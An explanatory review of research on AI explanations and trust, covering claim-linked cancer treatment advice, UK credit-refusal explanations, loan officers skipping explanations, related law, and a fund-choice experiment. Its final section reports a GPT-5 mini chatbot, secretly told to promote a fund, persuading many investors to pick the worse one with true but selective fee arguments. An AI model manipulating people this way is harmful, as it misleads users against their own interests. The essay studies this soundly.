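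This works only if the link leads to the right passage. The same guideline might recommend six months of hormone therapy for men at intermediate risk. A link to that passage would seem to support the wrong claim, and a hurried reader might not notice that it concerns other patients. Vladika and colleagues tested several ways of choosing the passage. The best ranked the right passage first in 75% of cases and in the top three in 91.9%.

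Splitting advice into claims can also distort the evidence. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), two doctors assessed 46 claims that a different program had extracted from 20 sentences. One sentence reported that melatonin had reduced the toxicity of chemotherapy in "some studies", and the program turned this into a broader association. Other claims left out the size of an effect, which a doctor needs to judge whether a treatment is worth its side effects.

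### Mistakes that pass the check

Vladika and colleagues had people with medical training judge the program's work on four sets of questions, including real cases from a tumour board, a meeting where specialists discuss a patient's treatment.

| Questions | Wrong claims caught | Answers improved | Answers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 on prostate cancer, used to tune the program | 78% | 20% | 8% |
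| 60 on prostate and breast cancer | 47% | 10% | 0% |
| 40 tumour board cases | 46% | 50% | 7.5% |
| 65 on neurology | 52% | 7.7% | 3% |

The program rarely flagged a correct claim as wrong, but it missed about half of the wrong claims outside the questions used for tuning. It was most useful for the tumour board cases, where it improved half of the answers. One supervised researcher judged those cases, while four doctors independently judged the 60 cancer questions.

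The paper's summary also mentions an 80% detection rate for hallucinations, which are statements the model has made up. That figure comes from another model, MedGemma, on the questions used for tuning. GPT-4o detected 25% of hallucinations in the tumour board cases, but there were too few for this percentage to mean much.

The remaining mistakes are probably harder than average for a doctor to find, because the program has already removed the claims it classified as conflicting with the passages it retrieved. A language model has checked each surviving wrong claim against seven guideline passages and accepted it, perhaps often because one of those passages seems to support it.

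Splitting an answer into claims isn't always the best way to make it more accurate. On an automated test of how well answers follow medical guidelines, GPT-4o improved by 1.1 points with claim-by-claim checking and by 2.9 points when it criticised and revised its own answer. Two small models gained more from claim-by-claim checking, and it made no difference for recent Gemini models. The method's clearer advantage is that the reader can check the individual claims.

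### What the trial measured

The clinicians in the trial by Adams and colleagues each gave 21 trust ratings, for a total of 7,476. The researchers compared the linked claims with more traditional ways of making advice transparent, using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings. The linked claims had an effect of 0.94, while the traditional methods improved on the baseline by 0.25 to 0.50.

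If the ratings follow a bell curve and 26.9% of clinicians trust the advice at baseline, an effect size of 0.25 would raise that share to about 36%, and 0.50 would raise it to about 45%. The same conversion gives 63% for the linked claims, close to the reported 66.5%. So the linked claims probably added much more trust than the traditional methods did.

The trial's summary of its findings reports only trust ratings. It leaves out treatment decisions, separate results for right and wrong recommendations, and how often clinicians opened the guideline passages. Without this information, a rise in trust could mean several things.

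An overall trust rate of 66.5% doesn't show whether clinicians could tell right recommendations from wrong ones. Suppose 90% of the recommendations were right. Clinicians could have trusted about 74% of the right ones and none of the wrong ones, which would be excellent. They could also have trusted 66.5% of both, or about 63% of the right ones and all of the wrong ones.

If most of the recommendations were sound, a baseline of 26.9% was too low, and the links may have given clinicians a good reason to accept advice they would otherwise have ignored. But an answer split into claims, each with its own reference, also looks careful to someone who never reads the references. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes earlier research in which people who saw answers in isolation found those with unfaithful explanations just as trustworthy as those with genuine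 ones. The trial's ratings alone don't show whether clinicians had good reason for their trust or were swayed by the format. They also measure an attitude, so they don't show what clinicians would have prescribed.

### Easier to check than to work out

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer. Verifying saves effort only if it is easier than working out the answer alone, as it was in their maze. They add that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever kind of explanation the AI gives.

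Treatment advice is partly like the maze. The claim about six months of hormone therapy is easy to check once a clinician has the guideline sentence that contradicts it. Without a link, finding that sentence might mean searching more than a hundred pages.

A list of true claims doesn't prove that a treatment is right for a patient in the way that a path crossing no walls proves that a maze has a way out. The recommendation also assumes that nothing else in the patient's case weighs against it. Hormone therapy may increase the risk of heart problems, and the man in the example had a heart attack in the spring. None of the four claims mentions his heart, even after the program corrects the duration, so the doctor could use the links to confirm every claim and still miss the most important objection.

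To find an omission, the clinician would have to read the patient's notes and check what the advice leaves out, which is much of the work of choosing the treatment herself. Readers are also bad at noticing omissions, as Park and colleagues found in their experiment.

A program could reduce this problem by listing every fact in the patient's notes and showing which claim, if any, takes it into account. The heart attack would then appear with no claim beside it. This wouldn't help if the heart attack was missing from the notes.

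Checking also takes time. The tumour board answers contained an average of 13 claims, so at 30 seconds per claim, a doctor would need six and a half minutes to check one answer. A specialist who treats prostate cancer every week might decide faster without the program, while a junior doctor could save an hour. *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026) describes UroBot, a chatbot for urologists that shows a preview of the source text with each response, which should save a few clicks.

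### Evidence without the argument

A linked passage, unlike a rationale, was written by someone other than the AI. If checking is what matters, sources should help people more than the AI's reasons do.

Kim and colleagues (2025) tested explanations and clickable sources in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They first listened to people think aloud while using a language model, then ran a controlled experiment in which people answered factual questions with its help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, including the wrong ones. Clickable sources made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. Justified trust requires both changes, and few of the explanations in this field have achieved them.

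Warren and colleagues, however, report that Kim's participants clicked on a source only 22% to 28% of the time, and suspect that the sources helped mainly by looking credible. That could explain why people accepted more right answers, but it hardly explains why they accepted fewer wrong ones, since a credible-looking source should make a wrong answer look better too. Even this few clicks may have been enough to reduce acceptance of wrong answers. If a quarter of the people who would have accepted a wrong answer open a source and discover the mistake, acceptance of wrong answers falls by a quarter.

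Kim and colleagues had also checked that the sources were accurate, so anyone who opened one was likely to find the right answer. A program that chooses its own sources may choose inaccurate ones.

The explanations themselves helped in one situation. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies. A reader can find a contradiction without outside knowledge, so this fits the argument that checking matters. But this benefit depends on luck, because a model can still be consistent when it is wrong.

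Warren and colleagues studied evidence more directly, in a fact-checking experiment with 208 crowdworkers. Each participant judged eight claims like those that fact-checking websites investigate. A language model gave a verdict on each claim and a percentage for its certainty. Some participants also saw reasons for the verdict, others saw reasons for the model's uncertainty, and a control group saw neither. Everyone could open the two documents the model had based its verdict on. Participants then chose whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research.

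Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong and with or without an explanation. They used the documents less when they had an explanation, but went back to them when the explanation seemed flawed or insufficient. Participants who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations, while those who trusted it less tended to use the documents.

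The last result is a reason to doubt that higher trust should be the goal. It is only an association, and it may mean that cautious people read more. But if extra trust makes people less inclined to check, a format that raises trust by 40 percentage points could discourage the checking it was designed to encourage.

The experiment doesn't show how much the documents improved people's decisions, because every group had them. In an early trial run, participants had to say whether each claim was true, with no time limit, and many read the documents and paid little attention to the AI. The two documents were short, so checking the AI's answer against them took almost as much work as answering without it. The researchers therefore changed the question and gave people five minutes per claim.

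Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reach a similar view of the wider research in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*. They argue that sources make an answer easier to check, while an explanation may make it feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. They also distinguish trying to verify an answer from succeeding, and note that most studies measure neither.

### When doctors do read the sources

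An obvious remedy for low click rates is to make people read the sources. The dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues came close to this by requiring its 46 physicians to judge whether each cited passage supported the AI's answer before giving their own final answer. The program highlighted the relevant sentences for them.

Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw the AI's answers with citations. They corrected 110 of their own wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the citations, because no group saw the AI's answers without them. It does show that physicians used the citations. When the AI was right and they were wrong, they switched to its answer in 76.9% of cases if they thought a citation supported it, and in 34.0% if they didn't.

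The numbers below, calculated from the published percentages, show how good a guide that judgement was. Three physicians rated the citations for each of 192 questions. An answer counts as supported if at least two of them thought at least one citation backed it.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Citations seem to support the answer | 143 | 11 |
| No citation seems to support it | 25 | 13 |

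Answers that the sources didn't support were much more likely to be wrong. But physicians who had just read the passages judged 11 of the 24 wrong answers to be supported. A doctor who rejected every unsupported answer would have caught 13 mistakes but also rejected 25 correct answers.

Chanda and colleagues think that when a wrong answer looks supported, the cited passage is usually about the right disease or drug but doesn't establish the answer, like the guideline's advice on hormone therapy for intermediate-risk patients. They suggest that programs should label whether a source proves the answer or only covers the same subject, though someone would have to check that label too.

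Physicians may not agree on what makes an answer easy to verify. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), physicians compared pairs of AI answers on five qualities. On a scale where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect agreement, their agreement was between 23% and 38% on accuracy, completeness and two other qualities, but only 9% on verifiability. Many of them saw the answers without citations, which may explain part of the disagreement.

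### The American rule on independent review

Linked claims look well suited to the American exemption from medical device regulation, which requires that professionals can independently review the basis for a program's recommendations. American credit rules instead require the stated reasons to be accurate. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so a program that diagnoses moles from photographs wouldn't qualify even with a better explanation. A program that gives treatment advice from written notes and published guidelines is much more likely to qualify.

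The Food and Drug Administration is right to consider how urgent the decision is when it applies this condition. Thirteen linked claims may give a clinician a reasonable basis for review before a scheduled tumour board meeting, but they are of little use to a doctor who has two minutes to decide.

A doctor with enough time can check linked claims against sources the AI didn't write, which she can't do with a persuasive paragraph alone. But the click rates in Kim's experiment show that providing links doesn't ensure people check them, and higher trust ratings aren't evidence that they did. Chanda's physicians missed mistakes even when they read the sources.

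Information about the model as a whole has a similar weakness. In *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (Hussain, 2024), physicians saw 12 invented cases of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, with predictions from a machine-learning model and results from a simulated clinical trial. After reading about the model's quality, physicians considered it more reliable, but most couldn't describe the validation procedures they had just read about. A developer could cite such a disclosure as a basis for review, even though it had mainly reassured the physicians who read it.

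The agency could ask developers to test whether the links help clinicians catch mistakes. Clinicians would review recommendations containing known mistakes, under realistic time pressure, and the developer would report how many they caught with and without the links. For the man with prostate cancer, one version could give the wrong duration with a link to the correct passage, another could link the same wrong duration to the passage on intermediate risk, and a third could give the right duration but fail to account for his heart attack. From the results for each kind of mistake, a hospital could learn which ones its doctors can be expected to find by following the links and which they will find only by going back to the patient's notes.

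## Loan applicants asked to spot a wrong refusal

Cancer doctors can compare an AI's advice with published guidelines. Credit card applicants can't check a refusal this way because lenders set their own standards, but they know their own finances and may notice if the lender's reasons don't fit them. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) tested how well 8,860 UK adults could spot wrong refusals when given different explanations. The research note came from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms and employed four of the six researchers. Participants did worst at this when they could read the exact rule behind the decision.

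### Five decisions and four explanations

Each participant imagined applying for a credit card. They read a profile of themselves, which they were told to treat as true, and the lender's decision letter. According to the letter, an algorithm helps the lender's staff find risky applications but doesn't decide alone. Participants knew that the algorithm could make mistakes. They could accept the decision, challenge it or say they didn't know, and they earned money for each correct answer.

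Everyone saw the same five decisions. The lender rightly accepted one applicant and rightly refused another. It also made three wrong refusals, each with a different error.

- **Wrong data.** The algorithm counted a debt collection account against an applicant whose profile showed none.
- **Reliance on one factor.** The algorithm rejected an applicant earning £180,000 because of a single debt collection account and considered nothing else.
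- **A relevant factor ignored.** The algorithm considered four facts about another applicant's debts and payments but not his income of £280,000.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four kinds of explanation.

- The data list showed six facts available to the algorithm, with the average for past applicants and the source of each. It warned that the algorithm doesn't always consider all of them.
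- The weighted factors covered only the facts the algorithm had used. A label such as "most important" gave each one's weight, and a note said whether it had raised or lowered the chance of approval.
- The combined version added averages and sources to the weighted factors, but still left out the unused facts.
- The last version was the combined one plus the exact rule that had produced the decision.

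No group received a bare refusal, so the experiment can't show whether any of these explanations is better than none.

All four were tables with a few fixed sentences around them. No language model wrote any of the text, so the results don't show how people respond to fluent prose, which might persuade them more and can also misstate the weights it is based on (see "Do medical and financial rationales name the facts that moved the answer?"). The tables were accurate because the algorithm was a small decision tree, a series of simple tests such as whether the applicant has any debt collection accounts, and the researchers could state exactly which tests it had applied. The experiment therefore shows fairly cleanly what people do with a true report of how a system decided.

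### More detail, fewer challenges

The first column of figures shows how people did with the data list, and the others show the difference from it in percentage points.

| | Data list | Weighted factors | Combined | Combined plus rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right acceptance | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Right refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong refusal: wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Wrong refusal: one factor | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
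| Wrong refusal: factor ignored | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| **All five decisions** | **82%** | **−3** | **−4** | **−7** |
| Said they had enough information | 62% | +12 | +13 | +16 |
| Felt confident about disagreeing | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

The overall score of 82% is only slightly better than the 80% that someone would get by challenging every refusal and accepting the one acceptance. But people with the data list weren't doing that, since 94% of them accepted the correct refusal. They could tell correct refusals from wrong ones to some extent, and the more detailed explanations made people worse at this.

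The overall scores also understate the possible effect on people whom a lender wrongly refuses. If 100 such people were split evenly among the three errors, then based on the figures in the table, about 73 would challenge the decision if shown the data list and about 61 if shown the exact rule.

Adding the rule to the combined explanation didn't change how many people recognized correct decisions. It reduced correct answers by 2 points when the decision used wrong data, 12 when it relied on one factor and 5 when it ignored a factor. By the break-even formula, an explanation that causes losses and no gains can't help overall, however accurate the algorithm is. But over 90% of participants already recognized the correct decisions, so there was little room for improvement.

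Wrong data was easy to spot because participants could compare two numbers. The letter listed one debt collection account and the profile listed none. This resembles Fok and Weld's maze, where anyone can see whether the path crosses a wall. To spot either of the other errors, participants needed their own idea of what makes a good borrower.

People given more detail were more likely to feel that they had enough information, even though they made more mistakes. According to the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025), people were asked how confident they would feel to disagree with a decision "if you thought it was wrong". Someone can be confident about that and still fail to notice a wrong decision, so the confidence result and the extra mistakes are less contradictory than they seem.

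The exact rule seems to have confused people about the algorithm's role. Only 34% of those shown the rule correctly answered that the algorithm compares applicants with similar people and flags risky cases for manual review, compared with 46% of those shown the data list. The rule ended with an instruction to reject the application, which may have led people to think that the algorithm made the final decision, despite what the letter said.

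### Refused on £180,000 a year

People with the data list saw these facts about the applicant whom the algorithm rejected because of one factor.

| | Applicant | Average past applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Debt collection accounts, last 24 months | 1 | 0.10 |
| Late or overdue payments, last 24 months | 0 | 0.14 |
| Credit already paid off | 100% | 47% |
| Credit limit in use | 11% | 38% |
| Annual income | £180,000 | £43,166 |
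| Total credit card limit | £6,000 | £10,257 |

Apart from the debt collection account, he looks like a very safe customer. He earns four times the average, has no late payments and uses little of his credit. The other explanations contained only the first row, with a note that this fact was the most important and had lowered his chance of approval. The last version added the rule, which was to reject anyone with more than 0.5 debt collection accounts in the past 24 months. (Nobody has half an account. The tree simply puts its dividing line between zero and one.)

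A reader can quickly confirm that the lender followed its rule, because 1 is more than 0.5. That doesn't show whether a single debt collection account should outweigh everything else in the table. With the data list, 77% of people challenged the refusal, compared with 71% with the combined explanation and 59% with the rule.

The letter for the correct refusal gave the same rule. That applicant had four debt collection accounts, earned £21,117 and was using 96% of her credit limit. The rule couldn't help anyone tell the wrong refusal from the correct one, because the applicants differed in facts it didn't mention.

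It is unclear whether the £180,000 refusal was wrong, because the applicant was invented and nobody could observe whether he would have missed a payment. Belton and colleagues counted it as wrong because they predicted that he would pay on time. A cautious lender might reasonably worry about a high earner who had recently let a debt go to collection. His income was also the only figure in the table that he supplied himself, and a real lender couldn't assume it was true. So the 41% who didn't challenge the refusal after seeing the rule hadn't necessarily reasoned badly. But doubt about the refusal can't explain the gap between the groups, since everyone judged the same applicant.

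### Two hypotheses

Belton and colleagues suggest that errors are harder to spot when people are shown more information. In the case with wrong data, the false debt collection account was one of six rows in the data list but the only row in the table of weighted factors. This could explain why people caught that error slightly more often with the weighted factors, but it doesn't explain the much larger differences for the other two errors, where people did best with the long data list.

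Their other hypothesis is that participants who were told a rule checked whether the lender had followed it rather than whether it was sound, perhaps because they thought the choice of rule was up to the algorithm. The best evidence for this is the drop from 71% to 59% for the £180,000 applicant, because the two explanations differed only in the rule. This isn't conclusive, because a fixed rule can also make a challenge look pointless, especially when the lender warns in the letter that it will reconsider only for a valid reason. Belton and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't design the experiment to find out why the explanations had different effects.

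The gap between the data list and the weighted factors may have a simpler cause. The tables of weighted factors left out the facts that the algorithm hadn't used, which were the ones that made the refusals look wrong. Participants could still find the applicant's income in his profile, but only the data list repeated it in the letter, next to an average of £43,166. Researchers could test this by adding a row to the weighted factors that reads "Annual income: £180,000, not considered". If people then challenged the refusal as often as they did with the data list, the missing row would have been the problem, and lenders could fix it without hiding how their algorithm works.

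Real applicants might behave differently from these participants, who had no card at stake and could earn money by accepting a correct refusal. Someone who badly wants credit has a reason to challenge a refusal whatever the letter contains. Real applicants also might not know that the average past applicant earns £43,166, which would make the data list less useful to them.

### Challenging this decision or improving the next application

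An explanation can help an applicant contest a refusal or get approved next time. To contest it, she needs to know whether the lender had the right facts, what it ignored, and whether its reasons make sense. If she only wants to be approved next time, she can accept the lender's rule and just needs to know what to change.

After each challenge, participants chose a reason from a short list, and the FCA's annex reports what share of successful challengers chose the right one. Multiplying this by the share who challenged gives the share of each group who both challenged the refusal and gave the right reason. When the error was wrong data, about 64% did both with the data list, and 73% to 76% with the other explanations. When the error was an ignored factor, about 31% did both with the data list, and 14% to 17% with the others. So if the lender had required the right reason, fewer than a third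 of people would have got the ignored-factor refusal overturned even with the best explanation, mainly because about half didn't challenge it.

The low figures for the £180,000 applicant are less informative. At most 19% of the people who challenged his refusal said that the algorithm had relied too heavily on one piece of information, but most said that it had failed to consider something relevant, which is equally true of his case.

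The weighted factors were much more useful for guiding the next application. Participants looked again at the applicant with four debt collection accounts and chose the change most likely to get her accepted. The correct answer was fewer debt collection accounts, which 67% chose with the data list and 83% to 85% chose with the other explanations. The question was easy for anyone whose table labelled one row "most important". The answer also isn't much use to her yet, because the algorithm counts accounts from the past 24 months and she may have to wait for the old ones to drop out.

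The exact rule can be even more useful. The algorithm rejected the applicant earning £280,000 because he had a late payment, had paid off no more than 2% of his credit, and was using more than 78% of his limit. He owed about £1,600 of his £2,000 limit, or 80%, which is roughly two days' income for him. Paying off £40 would bring him down to 78%, and this rule would no longer apply. The algorithm might still reject him, but the payment is small enough to be worth trying.

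That calculation is also a good argument against the refusal, since £40 should hardly matter to someone with his income. The rule gave people everything they needed to do the calculation, but only 31% of those who saw it challenged the decision. People can therefore miss the grounds for a challenge even when a clear and accurate explanation contains them.

### Counterfactuals

For the man earning £180,000, a counterfactual would be "You would have been accepted if you had no debt collection account in the past 24 months", because the algorithm accepts anyone with no such accounts and no late payments. This is good advice for his next application, but it doesn't show that the algorithm didn't use his income. If the lender sent the same sentence to the applicant with wrong data, she would see the mistake at once, because she has no debt collection account.

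Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, tested counterfactuals from the lender's side. Each of 288 participants decided whether to approve eight loan requests. Some worked without AI, and some saw only the AI's prediction and information about its confidence and accuracy. The rest also saw one of four kinds of explanation: similar past cases, weighted factors, rules or counterfactuals.

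Counterfactuals improved participants' accuracy overall, although people found them harder to understand. Weighted factors didn't improve accuracy compared with the other kinds of AI help, which broadly matches the FCA's results.

Cau and Spano report that participants relied on the AI more, and with less mental effort, when its predictions were correct. Their headline findings include no matching improvement when the predictions were wrong, so the improvement doesn't show that counterfactuals helped people catch mistakes. The experiment also wasn't large, with six conditions averaging 48 people each, and in their introduction Cau and Spano say only that counterfactuals "potentially" improved overall accuracy. They suggest combining several kinds of explanation, though the FCA's combined version did worse than its simple data list.

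People may not like counterfactuals even when these explanations help them. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021) describes counterfactuals as popular with academics but not with users. However, that research covered targeted advertising as well as loan applications, and a rejected loan applicant has far more use for a counterfactual than someone wondering why they saw an advert.

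### Loan officers who would rather not know

The FCA's participants received an explanation whether or not they wanted one. An applicant who challenges a refusal also depends on someone at the lender to look at the reasons again, and that person may prefer not to. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) tested this with people who acted as loan officers for a private American lender and decided on real loans of $10,000.

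In *Employees Aren’t Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026), the 2,512 participants reviewed pairs of loan requests from unemployed people who needed money for living expenses. They could see each borrower's race, gender, income and family size. In each pair, the AI put one borrower's risk of default below 10% and the other's above 90%. Participants could look at an explanation of what had influenced the prediction before choosing to follow the AI's recommendation or approve both loans.

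In the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, about 80% of participants chose to see the risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation when offered one. Some participants earned a larger bonus if the loans were repaid. They were more likely than the others to look at the scores and less likely to look at the explanations, particularly after learning that the explanations might involve race or gender. In one version of the study that drew attention to fairness checks, they were about 10 percentage points more likely than the others to skip the explanation.

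Chan interprets this as wilful ignorance. A loan officer who sees from an explanation that the AI marked a borrower down for being Black can't follow the recommendation without knowing that. Participants who learned that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers were more likely to override it. The interpretation is convincing because the effect of the bonus faded when the explanation was purely financial or the borrowers' demographic details were hidden. If participants had just wanted to save time, they would be expected to skip those explanations too.

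Explanations can reveal problems that accuracy scores miss. An AI might predict defaults correctly but base its predictions on something a lender must not consider. A loan officer can find that out only if the explanation accurately describes how the AI reached its prediction. A persuasive argument that the borrower is risky would not help, even if it were correct.

In a second experiment, Chan left out fairness and asked people how much they would pay for an explanation. An AI had labelled a loan high-risk, possibly because the borrower had a two-year employment gap. Participants then learned for free that the borrower had spent those two years studying full-time for a professional certificate, which is no reason to expect a default.

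After this, participants offered 25.6% less for the explanation than before, even though it should have become more valuable to them. If the explanation showed that the gap was behind the label, they would now know to discount the label. If it showed that something else was, the label might still be right. The amount offered rose, by 23.7%, only when the researchers guided participants through this logic.

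The same thing could easily happen when a lender reviews a challenge. Suppose an applicant writes that she left work for two years to study. The employee reading her letter may feel that he now knows enough to decide. But he can't tell whether the letter addresses the reason for the refusal until he finds out whether the gap in her employment lowered her score.

### What the law requires

European law comes closest to requiring explanations that help people contest a decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled that data protection law entitles her to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her data into that assessment. The court linked this right to her right to contest an automated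 decision, which she can't use properly without understanding how the decision was made.

The court ruled that an explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. It suggested that telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to give the information to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

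The FCA's results support the court's doubts about formulas, but for a different reason. The rule for the £180,000 applicant was one short sentence that was easy to understand, yet people challenged his refusal less often when they saw it. An explanation that people understand may still not help them contest a decision.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that significantly affect someone and are based on systems the Act classifies as high-risk, which include most systems that score individuals' credit. The decision doesn't have to be fully automated, so the right could apply to a lender like the FCA's, whose staff make the final decision.

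The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a new law has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2028 for others. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so lawyers could argue about whether it already applies. But the right depends on a system being classified as high-risk, and the classification rules were also postponed. Borrowers therefore probably can't rely on it before 2 December 2027.

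Under Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The lender can't just write that she failed to reach a qualifying score. According to the official interpretation, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to be helpful. The reasons must be accurate but needn't explain why a factor counted against her.

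If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to name the agency that supplied the report and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy and dispute any errors. This is close to ideal for the applicant with a false debt collection account, because the notice would give the reason for the refusal and tell her where to get the error corrected.

An American notice would give the £180,000 applicant much less information. It could truthfully list the debt collection account as the only reason and omit that the algorithm never considered his income.

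British rules are less specific. Belton and colleagues point out that the FCA's framework doesn't directly address how firms should explain AI decisions. Its Consumer Duty, however, requires firms to give customers the information they need for effective and properly informed decisions and, where appropriate, to test whether their communications work. If customers responded like the people in this experiment, a lender that tested its refusal letters only by asking them whether they had enough information would get the wrong answer. It would do better to send test readers a few refusals it knows are wrong and count how many they challenge.

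The European court's suggestion could help the £180,000 applicant if the lender chose the right example. The lender could tell him that he would have been accepted without the debt collection account, which would help with his next application, or that he would have been refused at any income, which would give him something to contest.

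## Written arguments in investment and funding choices

Someone choosing between two funds that track the same share index can sometimes calculate which is better, because the funds may differ only in their fees. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) gave people a choice in which one fund always paid more than the other. Without advice, 64% chose the better fund. The share was 87% when a chatbot argued for that fund and 34% when it argued for the worse one.

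### Why one fund always paid more

Each investor received 100 units of experimental money, worth 25 pence, in each of six periods. Investors first decided how much to put into a fund every period, and the rest earned nothing in a savings account. They saw the exact fees only after this decision. Fund A charged 2 units per purchase and took 9% of the final value, while Fund B charged 6 units per purchase and took 3%.

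Taking 9% at the end has the same effect as taking 9% off every purchase at the start, because growth multiplies whatever is left. The funds can therefore be compared by what remains of each purchase after both fees:

(amount invested − purchase fee) × (1 − final fee)

| Invested per period | Fund A | Fund B | Better fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 units | 43 × 0.91 = 39.13 | 39 × 0.97 = 37.83 | A |
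| 100 units | 98 × 0.91 = 89.18 | 94 × 0.97 = 91.18 | B |

Fund A is better for investments of up to 66 units, and Fund B is better from 67. The index multiplies both funds' results by the same number, so its movements can't change which fund is ahead. Someone who invested 100 units got 2.2% more from Fund B than from Fund A, whether the market rose or fell.

Few people seem to have worked this out. Fund B was the right choice only for those who invested 67 units or more. Without advice, 87.7% of them chose it, but so did 71.9% of those who invested less. Greubel and colleagues suggest that many people simply looked for the lower percentage fee.

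### A chatbot told to sell

The final sample contained 3,700 people recruited online. Of these, 2,300 were investors and the rest played advisers or a bank. The chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, and the researchers randomly chose which fund it should promote. They gave the chatbot the fees and the amount invested but no sales techniques. Investors didn't know the chatbot had been told to promote a fund.

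In other groups, the adviser was a person who earned £2.50 if the investor chose a particular fund. Most of these advisers had no special training, but one smaller group described themselves as professional financial advisers.

| Adviser | Chose better fund when adviser promoted it | Chose better fund when adviser promoted the other |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
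| Lay person | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The chatbots clearly persuaded more people than the lay advisers did. The evidence that they also outdid the professionals is weaker, because only 200 investors spoke to a professional. When the professionals promoted the worse fund, their results were statistically indistinguishable from the chatbots'.

Compared with no advice, the chatbot added 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and subtracted 29.3 when it promoted the worse one. By the break-even formula, it would have to promote the better fund in more than 55% of conversations to do more good than harm. It could easily have done so, since the same model was right 99% of the time when the researchers asked it neutrally which fund was better.

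Bad advice could mislead even people who had chosen well on their own. Among investors for whom Fund B was better, the chatbot's arguments for Fund A cut the share of good choices from 87.7% to 48.4%. Greubel and colleagues take this as a sign that financial literacy may not be enough protection. But many in this group had probably chosen Fund B out of habit, and so had no argument ready when the chatbot disagreed.

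The investors also had little reason to check. The worse fund cost someone who invested everything about 6 pence on average, while a human adviser could earn £2.50 by selling it. People might do the arithmetic more carefully for a pension, but Greubel and colleagues review research showing that real investors sometimes buy the more expensive of two nearly identical funds.

### True arguments for the worse fund

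The chatbot's arguments were mostly about fees, which were the right thing to discuss. It mentioned fees in 90.8% of conversations, and human advisers did so in 80.5%. The human advisers used a wider mix of other arguments. Appeals to risk or to the adviser's own expertise were fairly rare in both groups.

An argument about fees can be true and still favour the worse fund. Suppose an investor is investing 100 units and the chatbot has to promote Fund A. It could write that she will pay the purchase fee six times, and that Fund A charges 2 units instead of 6, so more of her money is invested from the start. She can confirm all of this. But the argument leaves out that Fund A takes a share three times as large as the other fund's at the end. Participants in Park and colleagues' experiment often missed omissions like that.

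Greubel and colleagues looked for what made the chatbot more persuasive than people. The number of messages, the types of argument, and measures of tone and readability didn't explain the difference. They then had GPT-5 mini rate how persuasive each conversation was, from 1 to 9. The chatbot's conversations averaged 6.22 and the human ones 4.73. Controlling for these ratings shrank the gap in success from 12.2 points to 2.2, or to 6.3 when the language measures were also included.

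The model was rating its own writing, which might have inflated the chatbot's scores, although ratings by Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 gave similar results. Investors also knew whether they were talking to an AI, so some may have trusted the chatbot because they expect computers to be good at fees, regardless of what it wrote.

A more important limitation here is that the comparison group had no adviser, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the chatbot's reasons from the effect of its recommendation. Some investors might have followed a message that just said "choose Fund A".

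### Telling customers about the bank's interest

Telling customers that the adviser has something to gain is an obvious remedy, but it made no measurable difference here. In the version with the bank's chatbot, another participant played the bank and received £2.50 if the investor chose the promoted fund. Investors knew that the bank's bonus depended on their choice. The gap between promoting the better fund and promoting the worse one was 54.8 points for the bank's chatbot and 52.8 for the neutral one.

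The result doesn't rule out a modest benefit. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, the disclosure could plausibly have kept up to about 9 in 100 investors from choosing it, or led slightly more of them to choose it. The researchers also ran the two versions on different days, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

The disclosure was also vague. Investors didn't learn how large the bonus was or which fund would trigger it, so they had reason to be suspicious but didn't know which fund to be suspicious of. "The bank earns £2.50 if you choose Fund A" would have been much more useful, though even that might not be enough. Greubel and colleagues cite an experiment by Salvi and others in which chatbots persuaded people to select sponsored products, and explicitly disclosing the sponsorship didn't significantly reduce the effect.

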